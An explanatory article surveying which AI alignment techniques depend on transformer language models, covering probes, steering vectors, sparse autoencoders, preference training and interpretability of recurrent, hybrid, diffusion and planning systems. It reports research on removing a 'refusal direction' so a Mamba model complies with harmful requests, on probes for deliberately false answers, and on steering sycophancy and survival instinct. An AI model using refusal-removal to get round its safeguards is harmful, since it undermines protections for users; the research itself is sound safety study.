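# Which AI alignment techniques depend on the transformer language model

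## What do today's safety techniques assume about the AI they are used on?

AI alignment techniques are methods for making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend, and for checking whether it does. Researchers developed most of the methods in use in 2026 on one kind of AI system, the large language model. Such a model is a neural network, nearly always a transformer, that learns by imitating human writing. Its developer releases it with fixed parameters, and people use it by exchanging text with it. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models.

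AI designs other than the transformer language model now have funding and staff. Some laboratories build robots that plan with a learned model of the physical world, and others want agents that keep learning for as long as they run. A safety method that works on Claude may fail on these systems, depending on which feature of language models it relies on.

### Making and releasing a language model

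A language model works on tokens: words, or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary that usually runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model first turns every token of its input into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors. In a transformer each layer does two things. The attention step moves information between positions in the text: the network computes a "query" for each position, compares it with a "key" at that position and every earlier one, and copies over more content from the positions whose keys match best. That is how, in a sentence about a trophy too big for its case, information about the trophy gets to the word "it". The feed-forward step then works on each position separately. Leaving some rescaling aside, both steps add their result to the vector that was there before instead of overwriting it:

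x ← x + Attention(x)

x ← x + FeedForward(x)

This running vector is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so it is a natural place to look for what the network has computed so far. The model uses the final vector at each position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

The parameters of the network, its weights, get their values mainly in pretraining. The developer collects trillions of tokens of text, most of it by human authors, and adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss

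L = −∑ₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that in fact came next. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If three writers in ten follow a certain opening with "however", the best prediction for "however" is 0.3. A well-pretrained model therefore holds an approximation to the whole range of human writing, good advice and fraud included, and a sample from it looks like something a person might have written. This human-like distribution over outputs is the imitation prior.

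Post-training narrows the model's range of behaviour. Developers fine-tune the model on example conversations and then on people's judgments of its answers, commonly with a KL penalty that keeps it close to where it started. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts at a task are scored and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer then fixes the weights and serves the same network to everyone until the next release. A user can still teach the model an invented word during a conversation, and the model will use it correctly, but the word exists only in the text of that conversation. The reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) object in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that almost nothing passes from one exchange to the next, so the system cannot adapt over months or years as an animal does.

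### Four properties and the techniques that seem to need them

The phrase "language model" runs together four properties that have no necessary connection:

- The transformer architecture settles how information moves inside the network, and so where a researcher with access to its internals should look.
- The imitation prior settles where behaviour comes from. Before any safety training, the likely outputs are already the sort of thing people write.
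- Frozen weights mean that the network a laboratory tested in March is the network that answers in June.
- The text interface lets people state what they want in words and read what the system produces, often including its written reasoning and the commands it sends to other software.

Engineers can train a transformer on robot video with no text, and they can train a network without attention to imitate text. So for each safety technique, we need to check separately whether it assumes a transformer and whether it assumes a model trained to imitate text.

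Interpretability, the study of a network's internal activations, seems to need the transformer, because its best-known tools read and edit the residual stream. Preference fine-tuning, which trains a model towards outputs that people rate higher, seems to need the imitation prior, because raters can only choose among candidates that already make some sense. Constitutional training has a model criticise, revise or rank outputs by a written list of principles, and seems to need both the text interface and a prior rich enough to give the principles meaning. Natural-language instruction, which tells the system what to do and what to avoid, also seems to need the text interface. Data filtering keeps dangerous material out of the training set, and seems to assume that the model learns from human text rather than from its own trials. Unlearning tries to remove such knowledge from a finished model,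 and seems to need frozen weights, because the knowledge may come back if the weights keep changing. Dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a system can do something that would enable severe harm, also seem to need frozen weights, because the result describes the network as it was when tested. Red-teaming searches for inputs or situations that make a system misbehave, usually by attacking it with written prompts.

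This section gives first impressions, some of which will turn out to be wrong. The most disputed property is the imitation prior, the tendency to act like the people whose text the model was trained on. Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* argues that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation, and that their fairly sensible way of following instructions has the same source. On this view, an agent built around reinforcement learning is a different class of algorithm, and good behaviour in language models is no evidence about how such an agent will behave. Byrnes supports this with argument rather than experimental results. Silver and Sutton also see language models as dependent on imitation, but they object to this dependence because they think imitation and human ratings limit what a system can discover. They also point out that coding and tool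 use increasingly rely on execution feedback, where the agent runs its code and observes what happens. The imitation prior therefore already contributes less to language models' abilities than it once did.

### Systems that lack some of the four

The main alternatives, in rough order of how much they give up, are these:

| System | Transformer | Imitation prior | Frozen weights | Text interface |
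|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present chat model | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Diffusion language model | usually | yes | yes | yes |
| Chat model with stored memory | yes | yes | yes, but the memory changes | yes |
| Hybrid or recurrent language model | in part, or not at all | yes | yes | yes |
| Vision-language-action model | usually | yes, over movements | yes | for instructions only |
| World-model planner | usually | no | usually | no |
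| Agent that learns mainly from experience | open | little or none | no | in part |

A diffusion language model starts from a sequence of blanks or noise and fills in many positions together over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. Google DeepMind demonstrated one, Gemini Diffusion, in 2025. The underlying network is usually a transformer trained on ordinary text, so it still has all four properties. But the change in writing order affects any safeguard that reads an answer token by token and cuts it off when it turns harmful.

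A transformer's attention keeps a key k and a value v for every earlier token, so its working memory grows with the length of the text. Recurrent language models drop attention and compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size. In Gated DeltaNet, one such design, each token adds a small matrix k vᵀ to a stored matrix, older content fades, and the model reads the matrix with a query at later tokens (Young, 2026, *WriteSAE*). Hybrid models, which alternate recurrent layers with attention layers, are already in general use, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. A researcher who watches only the residual stream of these models misses part of what they carry forward, because some of it is in the matrix.

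Vision-language-action models control robots. Google DeepMind and the start-up Physical Intelligence both make them. Builders usually take a network pretrained on images and text and train it to turn camera pictures and an instruction into movements. The typical training method is behaviour cloning, in which the network learns to reproduce what the robot did in recorded demonstrations. These models therefore keep an imitation prior, but over arm movements instead of sentences. They output motor commands instead of text, and their instructions don't have to be text either. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested a model of this family called Octo, pretrained on more than a million robot trajectories, and gave it its goals as pictures.

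### One decision of a world-model planner

Assran and colleagues compared Octo with their own system, V-JEPA 2-AC, which was built at Meta and chooses movements quite differently. It contains a world model, a network that predicts what the scene will look like after a given action. The world model predicts features, the numbers a separate video encoder uses to summarise an image, rather than pixels. The encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video, and the world model from under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm.

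1. The encoder turns the current camera frame into a 16 × 16 grid of feature vectors. It does the same with a goal image, a photograph of how things should look when the task is complete. The planner also receives seven numbers for the position, orientation and grip of the robot's hand.
2. The planner draws many random sequences of movements. At the start they come from bell curves centred on no movement at all, with a cap of about 13 centimetres on each step.
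3. For every candidate sequence the predictor computes the features that the scene should have at the end of it, feeding each prediction back in as the input for the next step.
4. The planner scores each candidate by E = ‖ẑ − g‖₁, where ẑ stands for the predicted features and g for the features of the goal image. The double bars mean that one adds up the absolute differences. A lower score is better.
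5. It keeps the best-scoring candidates, moves and narrows the bell curves to fit them, and draws again. After several rounds it takes the average of the final curves as its plan.
6. The robot carries out only the first movement of the plan. The camera takes a new picture, and the whole procedure starts over.

Engineers call this loop model predictive control. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) lists several planners that use it and notes that scoring by the distance between features can miss details that matter to the task. The formula also compares only the end of the imagined sequence with the goal, so knocking over a glass on the way affects the score only if it changes the predicted final scene.

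The planner is not a language model, but it still has some of the four properties. Its predictor is a transformer with 24 layers and about 300 million parameters. Its weights are also frozen. Robots in two laboratories that were not in the training data ran the same network without further training. The planner does not use text at any stage.

The imitation prior is harder to assess, because the training data did come from people, who had steered the arm by remote control. A vision-language-action model would learn from such recordings which movement the operator made in each situation. V-JEPA 2-AC instead learns what each movement led to, so a clumsy attempt is as useful as a skilled one, and the recordings included failures as well as successes. To act, the planner generates random candidate movements and keeps those that score well. Nothing in this process favours what a person would have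 done, whereas a chat model asked for a plan starts from plans people have written down.

Training also involved no reward and no task. *Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works the same way, training on recordings of unknown origin that contain no reward signal. Such a planner depends on features that distinguish the results of different actions. A network trained only to predict its own features can make accurate predictions by keeping all features nearly constant, but then every candidate action appears to lead to the same place and the planner has no basis for choosing. *Delta-JEPA* counters this with a second network that must recover the action from the difference between the features before and after it. On a simulated task of moving a cube, this raised the success rate to 79%, from 64% for the best of the three rival methods. At no point in this training do people compare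 outputs and pick the better one. The planner receives its goal as an image after the weights are fixed.

Only some systems with a world model plan like this. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, separates systems that use the model when choosing an action from those that use it only in training, as a simulated world in which to train a policy, a network that maps what the system sees directly to an action. A robot of the second kind runs without the world model after training, so an inspector would find no candidate actions or scores to examine.

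How seriously to take planners is partly a question of scale. V-JEPA 2-AC brought a robot's hand to within 4 centimetres of its target in three reaching tasks, and could grasp and move objects. For pick-and-place tasks the researchers had to supply two intermediate pictures besides the final goal. Its successor is much larger. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained a series of predictors from 22 million up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 robot platforms. The prediction error fell with computing power along a smooth curve,

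L(C) = A·C^(α − γ ln C) + E,

in which C is the training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Planning success improved along with it. Only models of 2 billion parameters or more reliably kept the gripper closed after grasping an object; smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped what they held. The tasks on real hardware are still grasping, lifting and putting down, so present planners say little directly about how a very capable one would behave. The curve does give their builders what language-model companies have long had, a way to estimate what more computing power will buy. And the 8-billion-parameter predictor has, in the description by Zholus and colleagues, a standard residual stream.

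This work is no longer done only at Meta. Yann LeCun, who proposed the underlying architecture and co-wrote the V-JEPA 2 paper, has since co-founded a company called Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs). Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that it raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round at a valuation of $3.5 billion. AMI Labs describes its product as world models that let agents predict the consequences of their actions and plan "subject to safety guardrails". A guardrail could be an extra penalty or a hard limit at the scoring step of the procedure above, which would be a safety method with no counterpart in the training of a chat model. The company also wants its systems to have persistent memory, which could let their behaviour change after release even if their weights stayed frozen.

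### Two ways to keep learning

A system can keep learning after release through stored memory or through changes to its weights. Stored memory leaves the weights unchanged. A program saves notes, past conversations or records of what worked, and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer assistants that remember users this way. People can read the memory and delete entries, and wiping it restores the system that was tested.

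Each weight update changes numbers that take part in many behaviours, and no single number corresponds to what was learned. After enough updates, the network that the laboratory tested exists only as a backup copy. Byrnes suggests that developers relying on interpretability would have to keep pausing the agent to analyse it again, while competing with firms that let theirs run. Any other test whose result is supposed to stay valid has the same problem.

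The matrix inside a recurrent language model falls between these cases. It is a memory, because it changes with every token while the weights stay fixed, but it is made of numbers that nobody can read as they would read notes. It usually lasts only while the model processes the current text. If a developer carried it over from one session to the next, it would be a stored memory without the main advantage of stored memory, which is that people can read it.

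Silver and Sutton allow for both routes, since they define a reinforcement-learning agent as one that adapts its behaviour by trial and error, whether by updating its weights or by adapting to feedback within its context. The agents they propose would operate in one long stream of experience. A health assistant, for example, would follow a person's sleep and activity for months. Its reward would come from measurements such as resting heart rate, whereas the reward for today's assistants comes from an expert's opinion of their advice. It might plan with a world model that it keeps correcting, and its reasoning need not be in a human language. Such an agent would do without frozen weights and without most of the imitation prior. Text would remain one channel among several. Users could still state a broad goal in words and report whether they were satisfied, and Silver and Sutton suggest using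 those reports to adjust the reward.

Systems can drop the prior to different degrees. Their own example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematical proof, which began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working against a proof checker. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to start from nothing. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe its planned "superlearner" as a system without pretraining that learns everything from its own experience, from motor skills upwards. They are investors announcing a deal, so this is a statement of aims. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that the company raised a $1.1 billion seed round in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. Four of the six new cofounders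 had worked with Silver at DeepMind, three of them on AlphaStar, the program that learned to beat top human players at the video game StarCraft II.

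## What breaks when only the transformer is replaced?

Recurrent language models such as Mamba and RWKV are the cleanest test of how much a safety technique depends on the transformer, because they drop attention but keep the imitation prior, frozen weights and the text interface. Diffusion language models usually keep attention, but they generate text over many rounds, which affects both how researchers interpret the network and how developers train it on preferences.

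### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Most interpretability tools used in safety work start from an activation vector h, the list of numbers in the residual stream at one layer and one position. A linear probe turns this vector into a score for some concept, for instance whether a statement is true:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A steering vector changes behaviour instead of reading it. In the usual recipe, researchers average the activations over examples that show a behaviour, subtract the average over examples that don't, and add a multiple of the difference while the model runs:

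v = mean(h | behaviour) − mean(h | no behaviour)

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the behaviour. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rewrites h as a longer list f, most of whose entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

f = ReLU(W_E h + b_E),  ĥ = W_D f + b_D

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second keeps most entries of f at zero. Many recent versions instead keep only the k largest entries. Each entry, or feature, has its own direction in W_D, and researchers guess its meaning from the passages that activate it. They can also use the direction to steer the model.

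None of these formulas contains a query or a key. The tools require a vector that affects later layers when someone changes it. Recurrent language models have one, because their layers also add their output to a running vector: x ← x + Recurrent(x). Only experiments can settle whether honesty or refusal lies along a single direction in that vector.

### The first trial on recurrent models

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three methods developed on transformers on Mamba and RWKV. The steering tests used two-choice questions about seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct. The closest comparison was between a Mamba model of 2.8 billion parameters and BTLM, a transformer of about the same size trained on the same text. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and at most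 0.2 in BTLM. Among larger models, RWKV responded less than Llama 2 on sycophancy and refusal, though its responses were steadier as the steering got stronger.

Paulo and colleagues also computed the same difference of averages on the recurrent state, and adding it there changed behaviour too. A single addition just before the reply made RWKV tell a story in French about a dog. Steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, probably because changing the residual stream already changes the state.

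Their second method was the tuned lens, which shows what a network would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. For each layer, researchers train a small linear map that converts that layer's vector into the form the output stage takes as input. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, the predictions improved steadily from layer to layer. The lens relies on layers that add updates to a running vector, so this result is less surprising than the one on steering.

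The third experiment is closest to a safety problem. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and wrongly when it contained Bob. They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob, where the model's output was false. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a false one; guessing gives 0.5. A probe built from the difference of averages scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM, and logistic regression scored 0.76 and 0.69. A related detector, meant to flag the Bob cases as abnormal, did slightly worse on Mamba.

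The probes performed no worse on average without attention, but they weren't very good to begin with. Scores also varied widely between tasks. The Mamba probes scored above 0.9 on some tasks but did no better than guessing on two of the arithmetic tasks, and the same was true of the transformer probes. Paulo and colleagues left out circuit analysis, which traces a computation through the parts of a network.

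### Refusal and features in newer models

Work from 2026 extends the result to larger models and to the behaviour that matters most for current safeguards. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) combined all three tools on a 35-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet hybrid, training probes for behavioural traits and using a sparse autoencoder to turn them into steering vectors.

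*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested whether refusal is specific to transformers. In transformers, removing one direction from the activations can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. The researchers took such a direction from a transformer, mapped it into a Mamba model, and removed it there. The Mamba model then complied with requests it would otherwise have refused, whereas removing a random direction had far less effect. Results were weaker for RWKV-6 and for the attention layers of a hybrid called Zamba2. In recurrent layers, the researchers had to read the direction from what the layer was newly writing. Both defenders and attackers could benefit from these results, because a monitor for refusal and the method for switching refusal off could each carry over to a new architecture.

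A stronger claim is that the two architectures learn the same concepts. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) compared the features of a small Mamba model with those of Pythia, a small transformer, on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They matched each Mamba feature to the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features were active divided by the number on which at least one was. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's features were "aligned" with a Pythia feature.

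The data support a much weaker conclusion than that figure suggests. Even the best-matched pair of features had a similarity of only 0.41, so the two disagreed on most of the tokens involved. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the 0.35 cut-off for alignment based on the scores they had observed, and they had no baseline from random pairs. The Mamba dictionary had 12,288 features and the Pythia dictionary had 32,768, which gave each Mamba feature more chances of a fairly good match by luck.

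The size difference also makes their most interesting example hard to interpret. One Mamba feature responded to times in tables, slashes in web addresses and the hyphen in "K-12", while the matching Pythia feature responded only to the line break after a time in a table. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited state forces unrelated things together. But a larger dictionary should split broad features into narrower ones in any network, so the size difference could also explain the result.

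### The matrix that residual tools cannot replace

All of these methods look at vectors. Gated DeltaNet also has its matrix memory S, and the full rule for updating it is

Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜ kₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜvₜᵀ.

Here α controls how fast old content fades, and β controls how strongly the new token overwrites what the matrix held under the same key. The last term, the write, is a rank-one matrix, which means it is the product of one column of numbers and one row.

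A sparse autoencoder on the residual stream learns vectors, so none of them can replace a write. Researchers could flatten the matrix into a vector of 16,384 numbers and train an ordinary autoencoder on that, but each learned direction might then blend several writes and so could not replace any one of them. Young's WriteSAE method gives every dictionary entry the form of a write, a column times a row, so each entry takes only 256 numbers.

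Young tests the method by replacing the model's own write with an entry at a position where that entry is active, then letting the model continue. Two control runs delete the write or insert a random entry instead. The score is the KL divergence between the model's final predictions with and without the edit, which measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. In the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, inserting the learned entry changed the prediction less than deleting the write did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. In a Mamba-2 model, with entries reshaped to suit its different kind of write, the figure was 88.1% of 2,500 positions.

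The learned entry disturbed the prediction less than deletion did, but that is a modest standard. In one layer, the median disturbance was 0.40 with the learned entry and 1.09 with deletion. In an earlier layer, it was 2.07 and 2.82, so the learned entry still changed the prediction a great deal. For steering, a formula based on the model's fading rates and queries determines what to write to promote a given word. Writing this into three consecutive positions at three times the normal strength made words that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th appear in every continuation, up from a third.

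Young, the only author, is open about where the method fails:

- On a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters the replacement test came out at chance, 48%, although the autoencoder had rebuilt the state more accurately than on the small model.
- The formula for predicting the effect of a write did not work on Mamba-2.
- The steering method based on that formula had no effect on Mamba-2 in 3,600 trials.
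- Entries of rank two, which are more flexible, brought almost no gain.

The special shape may not be necessary. In the part of the small Qwen model that Young studied most, an ordinary autoencoder on the flattened matrix did as well (91.4% against 91.3%) after a standard decomposition extracted the main column and row from each of its entries. The failure at 4 billion parameters is the most serious problem, because most hybrids in use are larger than that. For now, people inspecting a hybrid have good tools for the residual stream and an experimental one for the matrix.

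### What attention heads show in a hybrid

Some tools do depend on attention. Each head in an attention layer produces a table of weights that records how much each position drew from each earlier one. Researchers use these tables to find the heads that copy a name, look up a fact or pick the letter of an answer. A purely recurrent model has no such tables. A hybrid has them only for its few attention layers, so an analyst who relied on them would miss whatever the other layers do.

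Early results suggested that very little breaks, because hybrids still seemed to rely mainly on attention. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) tested hybrids on retrieving information given earlier in the text. Switching off attention reduced accuracy to zero, while keeping just 15% of the attention heads left it nearly perfect. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) converted a small Llama model into a hybrid with 20 attention heads and 492 recurrent heads, then removed heads one at a time. Eleven attention heads and five recurrent heads were critical for retrieval. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that steering interventions on two hybrids had a larger effect when applied to their attention part.

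Removing a part shows whether the model still works without it, but reveals little about what the part contributes. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, transplanted activations instead. They gave Qwen3.5 a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. Then they ran a second prompt asking about a different key in the same list, and replaced the output of one block of recurrent layers, at the last position only, with its output from the first prompt. The model answered the first prompt's question in 97 to 99% of cases. The recurrent layers determine which key the attention layer just after them looks up.

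When Zeng and colleagues removed that block from the 9-billion-parameter version, accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers made up for the loss, so a removal experiment on that model would not have revealed the block's role. In the smaller version, accuracy fell to 13%. Someone who studied only the attention heads would see which entry the model read, but not how the model selected it.

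In some hybrids, recurrent layers also do part of the lookup. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) tested seven hybrids on questions that require two steps, such as where the ball is if it belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden. In the hybrid Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of the step from "Alice" to the answer on one version of the task, though only four of the 28 layers that move information between positions are attention layers. But when the researchers wrote a different fact into the recurrent memory after the last attention layer, four of the seven hybrids shifted towards it, and the odds of the new answer rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. Neither the architecture nor the training explained which hybrids did this.

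Kale and colleagues relied on linear probes and transplanted activations, and both worked in all twelve of their models. But after an attention layer had used the name to find the place, a probe could still read the name from the residual stream, even though the name now had less influence on the answer, or none. Detecting a concept with a probe therefore doesn't prove that the rest of the network will act on it. This applies to transformers too, since several of the twelve models were ordinary transformers.

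### Reading and steering a diffusion model

A diffusion language model fills in blanks in rounds and has a residual stream at each round, so researchers must choose which positions and rounds to study. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two such models, Dream (7 billion parameters) and LLaDA (8 billion). They trained one set on positions that were still blank and another on positions already filled. Both sets produced features that a language model could describe well enough to predict when they would be active.

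Wang and colleagues steered by adding a feature's direction in each of 30 rounds. They scored the results by how much more the intended concept appeared, adjusted for fluency. In the deepest layer they tested, the diffusion model Dream scored 0.38, while Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model of similar size, scored −0.02. Qwen2.5 did better in one middle layer. Part of Dream's advantage may come from repetition, since the direction is added repeatedly while a diffusion model can still revise its text.

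The timing of the push matters. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) tracked features through the rounds in four diffusion models and found that attributes settle at different times. In MDLM, a small model, the topic features had made half of their total change after 2% of the rounds, and the sentiment features after 23%. In Dream, all the attributes settled in the last quarter of the rounds. The researchers therefore compared a constant push with an adaptive one, which is strongest while the attribute is forming. They also tried an ordinary steering vector, the difference of averages. The first number in the table is a classifier's confidence, in per cent, that the text has the intended sentiment, topic or style. The second is fluency, rated from 1 to 5 by a language model.

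| Model | No steering | Steering vector | Autoencoder, constant | Autoencoder, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34 / 2.3 | 70 / 1.3 | 90 / 2.1 | 89 / 2.2 |
| SEDD | 33 / 2.2 | 97 / 2.1 | 98 / 2.0 | 89 / 2.2 |
| LLaDA | 35 / 3.6 | 53 / 3.4 | 95 / 2.6 | 85 / 3.0 |
| Dream | 31 / 3.8 | 96 / 3.0 | 99 / 2.1 | 99 / 2.2 |

The plain steering vector worked well on SEDD and Dream, had a weak effect on LLaDA and badly damaged MDLM's text. All four are diffusion models, so a developer can't assume that a method will work on one because it worked on another. Zhou and colleagues did not test refusal or deception. If these traits also settle at particular times, a monitor that checks only one round could run too early to detect them or too late for them to be changed.

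### Preference training without exact probabilities

Training methods raise a different problem. A common form of preference fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation or DPO, starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one y₊ and a rejected one y₋. It minimises

loss = −log σ(β[log π(y₊)/π₀(y₊) − log π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)]),

in which π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability under a fixed copy from before the training, and β is a constant. Dividing by π₀ does the work of the KL penalty. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

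The DPO formula uses the probability of a complete answer. In a model that writes from left to right, the log-probability of the answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which are also used in the pretraining loss. This is true of transformers, Mamba and hybrids, so DPO applies to all of them unchanged. A masked diffusion model can reach the same answer by filling in its blanks in any order. For an answer of 100 tokens, filled in one at a time, there are more than 10¹⁵⁷ orders. Computing the exact probability would require summing over all of them, which no computer can do.

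Developers use a lower bound instead, called the evidence lower bound or ELBO. They blank out a random share t of the answer, ask the model to restore the missing tokens, and average over many random choices:

B(y) = E[(1/t) ∑ log p(yᵢ | the tokens still visible)] ≤ log π(y)

The sum runs over the blanked positions. In a well-trained model, B is close to the true value, but an estimate of B from a few random maskings is noisy. DPO needs four of these estimates for each pair of answers, one for each answer under each of the two copies of the model. Because the loss applies a nonlinear function to the estimates, their noise also makes the loss wrong on average.

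Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, proved that the variance of the combined estimate sets a limit on both kinds of error. To reduce that variance, they drew eight samples for each estimate and gave each sample its own value of t, which they showed to be the best use of a fixed number of samples. They also applied the same maskings to the model and its fixed copy, so that much of the noise cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. After training on 350,000 pairs, LLaDA gained 4.7 points on a test of school mathematics, 4.0 on following instructions and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, a test of answers to difficult user requests. These tests measure usefulness, so they don't show whether preference training makes a diffusion model refuse harmful requests as reliably as it does a transformer that writes from left to right.

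The substitution has since become routine. *LLaDA2.0* (2025), which scaled diffusion language models to 100 billion parameters, used it on 1.5 million preference pairs and drew only one random sample per estimate. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapted it to feedback on single answers, which is easier to collect than comparisons. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty because its updates also depend on the probability of the model's own outputs. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that noise in the estimates can destabilise training, and reduces it by changing how the model generates those outputs.

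## Can interpretability tools read an agent that plans without language?

Researchers have decoded a plan from the neural network of an agent that played a small puzzle game without processing any language, and changed the agent's moves by editing that plan. They knew in advance which concepts to look for. Results are weaker for world models trained on video, where it is harder to know what to look for.

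### A plan inside a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning in 250 million steps. Its network has three recurrent layers, with no attention and no separate world model. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move. Of the four properties of a language model, this agent has only frozen weights.

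Earlier studies had found that such agents solve more levels if they have to wait before their first move, which suggests planning. A large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, though. Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside the network for two concepts at each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

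Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The rest of the recorded game shows which value was correct, so nobody has to label the examples by hand. For each value k, a linear probe computes the score w_k · g from the 32 numbers g stored at that square, then predicts the value with the highest score. The probe has only 160 parameters, too few to work out a plan itself. It did far better than a probe given the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network keeps its plan for a square at the matching place in its memory.

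Decoding all 64 squares at once gives a map of arrows that changes as the agent computes. Routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the agent starts with a short route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates. Over those updates, the decoded plan became better at predicting the agent's later moves. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, consisting mainly of selected examples in which it replaces one route with another.

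The researchers then edited the plan by adding a probe's own vector to the memory of a square:

g ← g + w_k

They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short path and a direction vector to the first square of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long path in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in 28 to 34% of cases, with large differences between runs. In another 200 levels, the aim was to make the agent push a box along a longer route. This worked in 56%, 73% and 81% of cases in the three layers, compared with 32%, 31% and 4% for random vectors.

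If this worked on more capable agents, a supervisor could see in advance where an agent was going to push something. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in one other game and one other type of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan this way. The method also benefited from the network's memory having the same 8 × 8 grid layout as the board. Few real environments divide into squares that researchers can ask the same two questions about.

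An explicit planner such as V-JEPA 2-AC makes part of this work unnecessary because its program already lists the candidate movements and their scores. But the scores depend on predicted features, so researchers have to find out what those features represent to explain why the planner chose one movement over the others.

### Finding the ball in a world model

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two networks that predict the next frames of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens and uses a transformer to predict the next tokens. DIAMOND is a diffusion model built on a U-Net, which compresses the image step by step to a narrow middle layer, called the bottleneck, and then expands it again. Zhang took the true positions of the ball and paddle from the game console's memory.

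Zhang trained linear probes and small nonlinear networks on activations from 10,000 frames per game and scored them by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, the best linear probe scored 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 at DIAMOND's bottleneck. For its vertical position, the scores were 0.58 and 0.57. Probes also recovered the paddle position and the game score almost perfectly, but so did a linear probe on the raw pixels, so that result doesn't show what the models learned. The ball is a better test because the raw-pixel probe failed on it.

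In one of DIAMOND's later layers, where the network expands the image again, the linear probe scored −0.27 on the ball's horizontal position and the nonlinear one scored 0.91. Someone who used only the linear probe would conclude that this layer didn't encode the ball's horizontal position. Zhang suggests that shortcut connections from earlier layers mix the information nonlinearly. In Pong, a linear probe on the same layer scored 0.95. A concept can therefore lie along a single direction in one layer or game but not in another, even within the same architecture. Steering vectors also depend on concepts lying along such directions. If no single direction in a layer corresponds to "ball further left", adding a vector there can't be expected to move the ball left.

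Part of the gap may come from the linear probe overfitting. A linear probe that finds nothing useful should score about zero, and it scores below zero when it has learned patterns in its training frames that don't hold in new ones. Zhang's linear probes scored about −0.5 even on shuffled labels, where there was nothing to learn, so the size of the negative score doesn't measure how nonlinear the layer is.

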